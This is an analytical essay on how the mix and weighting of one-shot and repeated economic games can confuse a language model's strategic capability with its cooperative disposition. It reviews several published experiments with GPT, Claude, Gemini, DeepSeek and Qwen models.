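Psychologists face a similar problem with questionnaires because some people tend to agree with any statement, a habit called *acquiescence*. Suppose a questionnaire measures talkativeness with statements such as "I talk a lot" and "I am usually quiet", and scores the second in reverse. Talkativeness raises the score on both statements, as disposition does in both types of game. Acquiescence raises the score on the first and lowers it on the second, just as capability raises the score in repeated games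 and lowers it in one-shot games.

Both kinds of error appear in this field. According to *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests*, if all statements point the same way, acquiescence should produce a component on which every item loads positively. In an early version of the questionnaire in *The Development and Validation of the Epistemic Vice Scale*, which had 40 items pointing in both directions, the two factors split the items by the direction of their wording, with only one exception.

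Psychologists often use equal numbers of statements in each direction so that acquiescence cancels in the total. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* found that the bias cancelled in the scale scores, but that a separate acquiescence factor was still needed to explain answers to individual items. Full cancellation requires acquiescence to affect both kinds of statement equally on average, which *Measuring single constructs by single items* lists among several improbable assumptions. The corresponding assumption for games is that the positive and negative capability loadings have the same average size.

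The evidence for a general cooperative trait in people needs the same scrutiny. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* found that willingness to cooperate was stable across settings and over time in more than 7,000 people from four countries. *Caring Cooperators and Powerful Punishers* analysed 12 measures of economic behaviour and found one factor for cooperation and another for punishing others. If the games in such studies mostly reward the same kind of reasoning, the cooperation factor could partly reflect ability. But charitable donations and offers in the ultimatum game both loaded on that factor, which counts against this explanation, because a shrewd selfish person would be generous only in the ultimatum game, to avoid a rejection.

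### Letting the data choose the weights

Some researchers use the first component as the score and let the method set the weights. This can make the confound worse. With four one-shot and two repeated games, the first component weights the one-shot games equally and gives the repeated games no weight, even if the researcher included them to balance the test. This happens because the one-shot games are correlated with each other, so their sum varies most. Moving from equal weights to these weights changes the score's correlation with capability from −0.28 to −0.63 and lowers its correlation with disposition from 0.83 to 0.63.

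Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) explain in *Ratings and rankings* that principal component analysis chooses weights to maximise the variance of the index, so the weights don't reflect how important anyone thinks each part should be.

Equal weights are not equal influence either. Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, start from the formula for the variance of a weighted sum:

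Var(Σ w_i x_i) = Σ w_i² Var(x_i) + Σ w_i w_j Cov(x_i, x_j), where the last sum covers all pairs with i ≠ j.

Because of the covariances, an item contributes more if it resembles the others. In the test with four one-shot and two repeated games, each one-shot game shares 48% of its variance with the equally weighted total, and each repeated game only 17%. Beauducel and Kock derive weights that equalise these shares. Their weights would bring the correlation with capability to −0.08 in this example, but the method is designed to equalise influence and reduces the confound only by coincidence.

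### How the ranking changes

A developer choosing between models may care more about how they rank than about any correlation. For example, a developer might compare three hypothetical models. The weak one plays almost at random and cooperates in 50% of one-shot games and 45% of repeated rounds. The middle one has learned that defection is usually dominant, and cooperates in 5% of one-shot games and 30% of repeated rounds. The strong one never cooperates in one-shot games but reciprocates well in repeated games, cooperating in 90% of rounds.

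| Share of weight on one-shot games | Weak model | Middle model | Strong model | Order (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46 | 25 | 72 | Strong, weak, middle |
| 50% | 47.5 | 17.5 | 45 | Weak, strong, middle |
| 80% | 49 | 10 | 18 | Weak, strong, middle |
| 100% | 50 | 5 | 0 | Weak, middle, strong |

The strong model loses first place when one-shot games get more than about 47% of the weight, and falls to last when they get more than about 92%. The weak model scores higher than the middle one under any weights, because it cooperates more in both types of game. Changing the weights can reorder two models only if each cooperates more than the other in some game.

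This example does not fit the linear model, because repeated cooperation falls from 45% to 30% and then jumps to 90% as capability grows. A straight line through these points would show a steady rise. If the developer tested only the weak and middle models, cooperation would appear to fall with capability in both types of game.

Real models can differ in similar ways. In Affonso's ten-round games, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and never in the tenth, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from nearly 100% to 56.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 would rank first under any weighting of the first and last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano are more than 84 percentage points apart in the first round but less than 3 points apart in the last, which resembles a one-shot game except that the players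 remember the earlier rounds. A score that relied heavily on final rounds would therefore barely distinguish those two models.

### Games with unequal spread

Some games separate models much more than others. If nearly every model defects in a one-shot game, that game hardly affects the ranking, whatever its weight. Paruolo and colleagues illustrate this with a university dean who wants publications, teaching and office work to matter equally, and so averages their scores with equal weights. If the scores are uncorrelated and the publication scores have a variance of 7 while the other two have a variance of 1, publications account for 78% of the variance of the average.

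A common remedy for unequal spreads is to standardise, which means dividing each game's scores by their standard deviation. This also changes the capability loadings and can reverse the composite's sign. Take the loadings of −0.25 for one-shot games and +0.15 for repeated games again. Suppose the one-shot rates have a standard deviation of 0.40, because most models either always cooperate or always defect, and the repeated rates have a standard deviation of 0.20. The standardised loadings are −0.25 / 0.40 = −0.625 and +0.15 / 0.20 = +0.75. In a test with half its weight on each type, standardising changes the composite's loading from −0.05 to +0.06. The share of one-shot games at which the sign changes rises from 37.5% to about 55%.

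The raw average measures how often a model cooperates, while the standardised average compares models in units of how much they usually differ. Both are valid, but two teams that run the same games on the same models could publish opposite trends if they use different averages.

### When the effect of capability depends on disposition

So far, capability has had the same effect on every model. But in a one-shot game, its effect should depend on how much the player cares about its partner. The linear model can allow for this with an *interaction*, a term that multiplies the two traits:

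C_g = b_g + d_g × D + k_g × K + h_g × D × K + e_g.

One extra unit of capability now changes the cooperation rate by k_g + h_g × D, which differs between models. Suppose h_g is 0.10 in one-shot games and zero in repeated games, and the other loadings are unchanged.

| Disposition of the model | Capability loading, one-shot | Capability loading, repeated | One-shot share at which the sign changes (illustrative) |
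|---|---|---|---|
| D = −1 (less cooperative) | −0.35 | +0.15 | 30% |
| D = 0 (average) | −0.25 | +0.15 | 37.5% |
| D = +1 (more cooperative) | −0.15 | +0.15 | 50% |
| D = +3 (exceptionally cooperative) | +0.05 | +0.15 | None |

When one-shot games make up 37.5% of a test's weight, capability leaves the score unchanged only for models with an average disposition. Each unit of capability raises the score of the more cooperative model by nearly 4 percentage points and lowers the score of the less cooperative one by the same amount. So no fixed mix of games removes the effect of capability for every model.

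If capability and disposition are independent, an ordinary correlation between capability and the score would miss their interaction, because its effects on cooperative and uncooperative models cancel on average. To detect it, a researcher would have to compare the effect of capability in groups of models with different dispositions, which requires a separate measure of disposition.

If more capable models act more consistently on whatever goals they have, differences in disposition should become easier to see as models improve. A test of weak models might then find little difference between developers, even if the difference becomes large a few generations later.

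### When capability and disposition are correlated

The six-game example assumed that more capable models are no more or less cooperative by disposition. This could easily be false, for example if the developers with the most capable models also do the most training to make them considerate. If r is the correlation between the two traits, and each has a variance of 1, the covariance between the composite and capability is

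r × (average disposition loading) + (average capability loading),

where both averages use the composite's weights. A composite can therefore correlate with capability even though its capability loading is zero.

Suppose r is 0.3 in the six-game example, so more capable models really are more willing to cooperate. The balanced test reflects this, and its score has a correlation of 0.26 with capability. With four one-shot and two repeated games, the correlation is −0.03, because the capable models' cooperative disposition nearly cancels the negative effect of their competence on the score. A researcher who picked the games to make the correlation vanish would choose this biased test over the balanced one.

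These cases are hard to tell apart when models from many developers are compared at once. Affonso found that a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation. OpenAI's small models went from cooperating 50.3% of the time to 1.5% over successive generations, while Google's Flash models went from 8.3% to 56.8%. Both series became more capable and faced the same set of games, so the mix of games can't explain why they moved in opposite directions. Differences in training could explain it, either by changing the models' disposition directly or by changing how they apply their competence.

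*Safety, or Just Capability?* found a similar pattern in safety tests. Among the six developers with at least four models each, the correlation between capability and safety within a developer's own models was positive for some and negative for others. The average correlation was −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks, and +0.26 for refusing harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. With so few models per developer, much of this variation could be chance. Models from the same developer may also differ in disposition. Anthropic's cheaper Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time in Affonso's games, and its larger models about 70%. Greater capability could explain that gap in these repeated games, but so could differences in how Anthropic trained the larger models.

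## Experiments that change the game and keep the language models fixed

The worked examples used invented loadings. Researchers can estimate real ones by having the same language models play under different rules and recording how each model's cooperation rate changes. The experiments in this section either do this or change the instructions given to a single model. None of them includes a separate measure of capability, so at best they allow a rough comparison between weaker and stronger models.

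### Four dilemmas, played once and repeatedly

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models, counting Google's Gemini 3 Flash as two because they ran it with and without a reasoning phase before its answer. The other four were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, and the low-cost Qwen3-30B. GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and all the other models from 2025.

The models played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and a traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand more money to a partner, whose business multiplies it by four. The partner decides whether to share the returns without seeing the investor's choice. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both receive that amount. If not, the player who named the lower price receives it plus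 $2, and the other receives it minus $2. Each player wants to undercut the other slightly, so step-by-step reasoning leads both to name $2.

Each model's task was to maximise its own points. It gave a probability for each action, and a program drew the action from those probabilities. The repeated version had an 80% chance of another round, and its prompt also listed the moves from the last three rounds. Each combination of models played three times.

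As a share of the possible gain from cooperation, where 0% means that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates, the models' points averaged 7% in one-shot games and 59% in repeated ones. The share differs widely between games:

| Game | One-shot | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10% | 77% |
| Trust game | 9% | 89% |
| Public goods game | 3% | 33% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 6% | 36% |

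These figures are based on points, but the first row also equals the average cooperation rate. Each cooperative choice in this prisoner's dilemma takes 1 point from the player and gives the partner 2, so the group gains 1 point. The same holds for the public goods game, where each contribution adds 50 cents to the group's total. In the trust game, the figure is the share of investors who invested, since sharing only moves money between the players.

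Repetition raised cooperation in all four games, but the effect was more than twice as large in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game as in the other two. The linear model treated all repeated games alike, which is evidently too simple. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round, before they had seen another player defect.

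Repetition also worked much better with a fixed partner. When partners changed every round and the models could see each partner's record, the average gain was only 32%. It fell to 23% when the record also covered the partner's earlier partners. Repeated games with changing partners are therefore a third type of game, between one-shot games and repeated games with a fixed partner.

### GPT-4o and the newer models

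Tewolde and colleagues report that GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most one-shot games, while the newer models almost always defected. They publish each model's cooperation rates only as charts, but the points allow an estimate for the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A player's average score there is

1 + 2 × (partners' cooperation rate) − (own cooperation rate).

The models knew nothing about their partners and all faced the same set of them, so the partners' cooperation rate should be about 9.7% for every model. GPT-4o scored 0.722, which implies that it cooperated 47% of the time. The implied rates for the other five models average about 2%. These estimates are noisy, and the formula gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an impossible −8%.

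The repeated game is harder to analyze, because partners react to a model's behavior and may therefore treat each model differently. If we assume that partners cooperate with a model exactly as often as it cooperates with them, the model's cooperation rate is its average score minus 1. The next table uses this assumption and sets Claude's one-shot rate to zero. The last two columns are composite scores.

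| Model | One-shot | Repeated | 10% one-shot weight | 50% one-shot weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3% | 82% | 74% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 81% | 73% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 14% | 77% | 71% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 3% | 77% | 70% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 75% | 72% | 61% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0% | 70% | 63% | 35% |

On these estimates, GPT-4o ranks fifth of the six models if only the repeated game counts, and first once the one-shot game gets more than about 13% of the weight. This small weight is enough because GPT-4o leads the other models by at least 33 percentage points in the one-shot game, while all six are within 12 points of each other in the repeated game.

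However, GPT-4o's fifth place is uncertain, because the gaps between models in the repeated game are often no larger than the sampling error and the ranking depends heavily on the assumption about partners. If GPT-4o cooperated 4 percentage points more often than its partners did, its repeated rate would be about 83%, and it would probably come first under any weights. Its first place in a mixed test is much more certain.

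GPT-4o earned the fewest points of the six models across the four repeated games, although Qwen3-30B earned even fewer in the prisoner's dilemma. So GPT-4o could rank first on a score based on cooperation rates even though it ranks last on points.

A developer probably shouldn't conclude that GPT-4o is kinder than its successors. Tewolde and colleagues describe cases where GPT-4o worked out that one action was dominant but still submitted a random mixture to stay unpredictable. This resembles the behavior of the hypothetical weak model that cooperates half the time because it plays at random. GPT-4o also did worst when cooperation required understanding a new rule. In one version of the games, players could let a mediator with a public plan choose for them. GPT-4o achieved 24% of the possible gain, compared with over 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini, partly because it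 often failed to delegate to a mediator that would have helped it.

This fits the prediction that more capable models cooperate less in one-shot games and more where cooperation is rewarded. But the pattern depends heavily on a single old model. Qwen3-30B was also much weaker than the other 2025 models in these games, yet it almost never cooperated in one-shot play. The difference may therefore come from when and how developers trained a model. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text produced by earlier reasoning models, which could teach even a weak model to defect.

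The stag hunt results suggest that newer models are not necessarily more competent in every game. In one-shot play, where players who hunt the stag together earn 5 points each, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.4 points, GPT-4o 3.3, and Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning 4.3.

### Calculation or habit?

A model may cooperate in a repeated game because it has calculated that cooperation yields a higher payoff, or because it has learned that people cooperate when they meet again. Researchers can test which explanation fits by varying the continuation probability and checking whether the model's cooperation rate changes.

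Tewolde and colleagues varied the continuation probability in the prisoner's dilemma. Average cooperation was 86% at a probability of 0.7, 77% at 0.8 and 84% at 0.9. They also cite a 2026 study of five language models in which Pal and colleagues likewise found that cooperation did not respond to the continuation probability.

This could be habit, but a calculating player might do the same. With these payoffs, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium above 0.5 and risk dominant above two thirds, so cooperating is the best choice at all three values if the partner is likely to reciprocate. At 0.7, a player should choose grim trigger over permanent defection if it sees at least a 43% chance that its partner plays grim trigger, and at 0.9 an 11% chance is enough. Players who trust their partners more than this have no reason to change, so a change would be expected only from players with serious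 doubts.

The scoring method could also give slightly different scores to a model that played identically in all three settings. The researchers always ran 15 rounds and gave later rounds less weight, to reflect the chance that the game would have ended by then. The first round counts for about 30% of the average when the continuation probability is 0.7, but little more than 10% when it is 0.9. A better test would use a continuation probability well below 0.5, where a selfish player should stop cooperating.

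### Tournaments with a shorter future

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) went below that threshold. They ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and continuation probabilities of 90%, 75% and 25%. Most tournaments started with two copies each of ten simple programs, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and two copies each of one Google model and one OpenAI model. After each of five phases, the best-scoring strategies received more copies and the worst lost theirs. In the prompt, they asked the language models to maximise their total score, told them the chance that the match would end, and required a short reason before each move.

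The table shows the models' cooperation rates. The researchers call the older model from each company "basic" and the newer one "advanced".

| Model | 90% chance of another round | 75% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (basic) | 63% | 47% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (advanced) | 85% | 77% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (basic) | 81% | 80% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o mini (advanced) | 88% | 87% | 96% |

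At 25%, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always defected, as a selfish player should, while GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever. Gemini's copies increased from 2 to 16 of the 24 players, and GPT-4o mini died out by the third phase.

The two models' cooperation rates differed by about 2 percentage points when the chance of another round was 90%, and by over 93 points when it was 25%. Averaging the first two tournaments gives Gemini 2.5 Flash 81% and GPT-4o mini 87%. Adding the third with equal weight lowers Gemini's score to 55% and raises GPT-4o mini's to 90%. GPT-4o mini cooperated more in every tournament, so it stays ahead in both averages, but its lead grows from about 6 points to about 35.

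The comparison between basic and advanced models is the only evidence on capability here. Both companies' newer models cooperated more in the two long games. Google's cooperated 22 and 30 percentage points more, and OpenAI's about 7 points more in each. The newer Gemini also made better use of cooperation against win-stay lose-shift, a program that repeats its last move if it scored well and otherwise switches. Its cooperation rate rose from 61% to 79% and its average match score from 29 to 38. Against grim trigger, it cooperated slightly more than its predecessor but scored less. The prediction is also that newer models should cooperate less when the future is short, but the tournaments can't test this because the older models did not play at 25%.

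It is also unclear whether Gemini 2.5 Flash is more competent than GPT-4o mini or just more selfish. Payne and Alloui-Cros treat the two as roughly equivalent products. If they are, the 93-point gap has more to do with how Google and OpenAI trained their models than with capability. Each tournament ran only once, and the mix of opponents changed as weak strategies disappeared, so chance or the changing opponents may explain small differences in the table.

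The researchers had two other language models classify a tenth of the models' stated reasons. In the shortest games, among the reasons on which the two classifiers agreed, Gemini referred to the likely length of the match in 146 of 148 and GPT-4o mini in 3 of 10. Gemini defected in all but one of those 146 cases. In the exception, it expected the match to last four rounds, when the true average was 1.33, and concluded that it should cooperate. This mistake suggests that Gemini was acting on its estimate of the length, although one case is weak evidence. GPT-4o mini could correctly state the 75% chance of the match ending and still argue that cooperation would build trust, so stating the number does not show that a model has used it.

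Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, played only in a separate tournament with a 90% continuation probability. The other players were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, a program that estimates the partner's strategy, and a random player. All three language models cooperated over 90% of the time. But after a round in which only the partner defected, Claude cooperated again 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 9%. Such rounds are rare when most partners are friendly, so these differences barely affect the average. We can't tell from this tournament whether Claude would have defected in a short game, as Gemini did, or kept cooperating, as GPT-4o mini did.

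### Changing how one model decides

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, keeps the model the same and changes how it chooses its moves. Two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, played each other in five repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, under one of three decision rules:

1. The basic agent simply answers the prompt.
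2. The short-sighted agent predicts the partner's next move and chooses the best reply to that move alone.
3. The planning agent draws one guess about the partner's whole strategy, with likelier strategies having a greater chance of being drawn, and chooses the plan that would do best against it over the rest of the game.

Defection is dominant in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, so the short-sighted agent has no reason to cooperate. Kang therefore predicts that short-sighted agents will settle on an equilibrium of the one-round game, while planning agents, which can take later rounds into account, can sustain equilibria that depend on them. He reports that the simulations confirmed these predictions.

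This is the closest these experiments come to raising strategic competence alone, because the model's knowledge and training don't change and only the planning agent thinks beyond the next move. It supports the idea that better strategic reasoning can raise cooperation in a repeated game. However, the improvement comes from a procedure Kang added, and a generally more capable model might not reason this way by itself. Both copies also use the same rule, so the partner becomes a better planner too, and a rise in cooperation can't be attributed to the player's own planning alone.

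Better planning doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Kang proves that, under certain conditions, planning agents eventually come close to an equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game, but that equilibrium could be permanent defection. One condition is that each agent's initial beliefs assign some probability to the strategy its partner actually uses.

### Why GPT-4 cooperated in the last round

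The final round of a game with a known end is another way to check competence. Guo (2023), in *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, had two copies of GPT-4 play a five-round prisoner's dilemma and explain each choice. Guo prompted GPT-4 to pretend to be a human who cared about maximising payoffs and thinking strategically, and added either "fairness concern" or "selfishness" to the prompt. Guo ran 100 games with each pairing.

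Two selfish players cooperated 9% of the time, a selfish and a fair player 19%, and two fair players 99%. After a round in which they cooperated and their partner defected, fair players cooperated only about 2% of the time, so one selfish player was enough to end cooperation in most games.

Guo used GPT-4 to classify the stated reasons for cooperating in the first four rounds. Over 95% included the hope that cooperating would encourage the partner to cooperate later, while fewer than 20% showed signs of altruism. On this evidence, GPT-4 should have stopped cooperating in round five, when there was no later round to influence, but the fair pairs kept cooperating.

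In some explanations, the players seemed to believe that defecting might provoke the partner into defecting in the same round, which is impossible because both players choose at the same time. Other explanations referred to the trust established in earlier rounds. Guo concludes that errors of judgement caused at least part of the cooperation in the last round. If so, a more competent model could avoid such errors and cooperate less, even if its goal stayed the same.

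However, cooperation may have been the right choice for these players even if some of their reasons were wrong. The payoffs were $300, $200, $100 and $0. A player who values the partner's money at least half as much as its own should cooperate even in a one-shot game, whatever the partner does. GPT-4 was told to be fair, which could reasonably imply such a goal, though it was also told to maximise its payoff. A more competent player with that goal would still cooperate in the last round and only its explanation would improve, so the cooperation rate alone would not distinguish the two players.

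Guo's payoffs are exactly 100 times those in the prisoner's dilemma of Tewolde and colleagues, whose repeated games also last five rounds on average. Guo's selfish pairs cooperated 9% of the time in a game with a known end, and the six newer models cooperated 77% of the time in a game with an uncertain end. The uncertain end may explain some of this difference, but the models also differed, and Guo's prompt asked for selfishness. To isolate the effect of the ending, a researcher would have to test the same model on both versions with the same instructions.

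## Experiments that compare reasoning and non-reasoning models

A *reasoning model* writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and its developer has usually trained it to do this well. Many developers offer such a model alongside an ordinary one from the same family, or let users switch the reasoning on and off, so researchers can compare behavior with and without reasoning. If reasoning makes a model a better strategist, it should lower cooperation in one-shot games and raise it in repeated games with partners who reciprocate.

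### One-shot games

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared pairs of ordinary and reasoning models from four developers. In their dictator game, the model has 100 points to share. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player keeps 100 points or gives them to the partner, who receives 200. In their public goods game, four players each keep 100 points or put them into a pot that doubles, so a contribution returns only 50 points to the player who made it. Each model played each game 100 times. The table shows how cooperation changed from the ordinary model to the reasoning model in each pair.

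| Pair | Dictator game, share given away | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek: V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Cooperation fell with reasoning in all twelve comparisons, as the theory predicts for a selfish player, but the size of the fall varied widely. DeepSeek-V3's cooperation could fall only slightly, because the model already defected almost every time. Most of the newer models without reasoning did the same in the one-shot games of Tewolde and colleagues. Claude's cooperation could have fallen much further but barely changed.

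Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason more without changing the model. In the public goods game, it cooperated 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% of the time when it had to write fifteen steps first. Five or six steps were enough to produce most of the drop. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again lowered cooperation by 57.7%.

This looks like a model working out that defection is dominant, but the prompt gave the model no goal. In one of the five-step chains that Li and Shirado describe, the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, so writing out the steps may have given GPT-4o a selfish goal as well as a better understanding of the game. The prompt also described future interaction as uncertain, and a model could cooperate because it expected to meet the partner again.

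The dictator game helps to separate these possibilities. It requires almost no strategic skill, since the partner makes no decision and the cost of giving is obvious. Better strategy therefore can't easily explain why the reasoning models gave away between 8 and 21 percentage points less than their counterparts. Reasoning may have made the models more selfish, or it may have weakened a habit of splitting money equally.

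### Repeated public goods games

Li and Shirado then put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four, in every possible mix, for ten rounds of the public goods game. They showed each model the others' choices after every round, but did not tell it in advance that the game would repeat or when it would end.

In the repeated game, groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average and groups of o1 earned 740. These figures appear to be the whole group's gain from cooperation, which would be 4,000 points if all four players contributed in all ten rounds. If so, GPT-4o cooperated about 98% of the time and o1 about 19%, almost the same rates as in the one-shot version. Reasoning lowered cooperation in both versions, so no weighting of the one-shot and repeated scores could reverse the trend.

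o1 did respond to its partners. It contributed more when it played with GPT-4o, while GPT-4o contributed less. In groups with two of each, cooperation started at 57.5% and ended below 50%. o1 earned more than the GPT-4o players in its own group, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave their models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven agents running the same model played for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, chose one of two groups and decided how much to contribute to that group's pot, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among the group's members. In one group, the *sanctioning institution*, members could also spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took 3 away. The other group had no rewards or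 punishments. If everyone contributed everything, each agent would earn 52 tokens per round. If nobody contributed, each would earn 40.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Tokens earned per round | Share of choices for the sanctioning institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 98% |
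| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 37.0 | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 41.5 | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 43.7 | 43% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 43.5 | 48% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 39.8 | 28% |

The four non-reasoning models contributed 15.4 tokens on average, and the reasoning models contributed 9.5. The non-reasoning models also earned more, 45.5 tokens compared with 41.1, although GPT-4o-mini earned less than three of the five reasoning versions. o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort played only one 15-round game each, so their figures are the least reliable.

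These results contradict the rule that more capable models cooperate more whenever a game repeats. But the non-reasoning models' success may not come from good strategy. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, several models kept cooperating by default even when their partners changed. This habit scores well in a group of seven copies that all share it.

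### A repeated game with one partner

Reasoning models sustained cooperation better than non-reasoning models in a two-player repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared an older generation without built-in reasoning (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) with a newer one (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2). Each model played 20 rounds against a program that was either generous or extortionate. The generous program always rewarded cooperation and forgave some defections. The extortionate program defected often but cooperated just enough to keep cooperation worthwhile for the model.

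The newer models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners, compared with 74% for the older generation, though the 74% appears to include human players from an earlier experiment. With extortionate partners, the newer models cooperated only 18% of the time. This may have lowered their scores, since such partners are designed to reward cooperation.

The average cooperation rate of OpenAI's models across both kinds of partner rose from 42.9% with GPT-4o to 54.4% with GPT-5.2. In the one-shot game of Tewolde and colleagues, the estimated rate fell from 47% to 3%. If both changes held in a single test, GPT-5.2 would have a lower composite score than GPT-4o once one-shot games had more than about 21% of the weight. This is only a rough illustration, because the two experiments used different payoffs and instructions.

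DeepSeek's models may show a similar reversal. R1 cooperated more than V3 in Affonso's ten-round games but less in Li and Shirado's one-shot games, although the prompts and partners again differed between the studies.

When the newer models played with generous partners, GPT-5.2 always defected in the final round (round 20), Claude always cooperated, and Gemini's choice depended on the partner's reputation and displayed emotions. All three are reasoning models, so reasoning alone does not determine what a model does when it has nothing left to gain from cooperating.

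De Melo and colleagues also used a *harmony game*, in which cooperation yields the higher payoff whatever the partner does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the newer ones always did. Some of the older models' explanations showed that they were trying to match the partner's previous move and had missed that cooperation was the dominant choice. Here greater competence clearly raised cooperation, without any need for reciprocity.

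### Why repetition did not help in the larger groups

Backward induction from a known final round can't be the main reason that reasoning models cooperated less in these experiments. Li and Shirado did not announce a final round, and the prompts that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues published give the number of the current round but not the last. The newer models in the 20-round prisoner's dilemma were told how many rounds remained and still cooperated with generous partners.

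**Group size.** Cooperation requires much more trust in a large group. Suppose there is a 90% chance of another round and each player either plays grim trigger, contributing until anyone fails to, or never contributes. In Li and Shirado's four-player game, contributing costs 50 points in the first round. It pays off only if all three others play grim trigger, and then it brings 100 points in each later round, or 900 points on average. If p is the chance that any one partner plays grim trigger, contributing is worthwhile when

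p³ × 900 > 50,

which means that p must be above 38%. In Li and Shirado's two-player prisoner's dilemma, 11% is enough, even though cooperating there costs 100 points in the first round instead of 50. In the seven-player game, if all seven agents stay in one group without sanctions, p must be above 72%. A competent but distrustful player could reasonably defect in such a group, and o1's greater willingness to contribute alongside GPT-4o fits this explanation.

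The punishment was harsh, but agents could avoid it by choosing the other group. One o1-mini agent joined the sanctioning institution in the first round, lost tokens to punishment, and then left and contributed nothing in the other group. When each punishment removed 1 token instead of 3, o1-mini's average contribution rose from 5.4 tokens to 6.1, but that variation ran only once, so the small increase means little. The ease of leaving probably mattered more than the strength of the punishment.

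In a repeated game, a model may correctly work out the best choice for the current round but ignore later rounds. o1-mini often justified contributing nothing by saying that this maximised its own payoff. Raising the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5 made full cooperation much more valuable, but each token contributed still returned less than a token to the contributor. o1-mini's average contribution fell to 1.4 tokens in a single run. The higher multiplier should have made contributing more attractive to a player that gave much weight to later rounds.

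*SODE* (2026), a study of social behaviour in language models, found the same error more directly. The reasoning models it tested often calculated the expected value of a single turn and defected when cooperation would have served them better. When the prompt emphasised a long horizon, a reasoning model cooperated more stably with generous partners, while an ordinary model's cooperation hardly changed.

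Written reasoning can sharply reduce cooperation in repeated games. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had copies of seven open models play four repeated games with a 99% chance of another round, and instructed them to maximise their long-term rewards. In one game, with the last 80 rounds in its prompt, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time when it answered directly and 6.9% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning. This was the model's worst result, and in the other three games it cooperated in every round even with reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a model more space to list past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

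Training could make reasoning models more selfish regardless of how well they understand a game, which would also explain why they gave less in the dictator game. Liu and colleagues show that training can change how much a model cooperates without changing its ability much. They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With an 80-round history, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which was not in the training data. Its scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same. However, 98% of the selected examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

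*Coopshift* (2026) likewise links the damage that long histories do to cooperation to *post-training*, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour.

One-shot logic has the most direct support of these explanations. Group size probably made the problem worse, because a model has less reason to consider later rounds when its partners seem unlikely to cooperate. Training could have caused both the one-shot logic and a more selfish disposition, and none of these experiments can separate the two.

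### Why reasoning is only a partial stand-in for capability

A reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart usually differ in more than reasoning. De Melo and colleagues note that the two generations of models they compared also differ in training data, size and safety training. When the researchers reduced the newer models' thinking, those models still did better than the older ones in the harmony game, so some of the improvement must have come from something other than thinking longer when making a choice.

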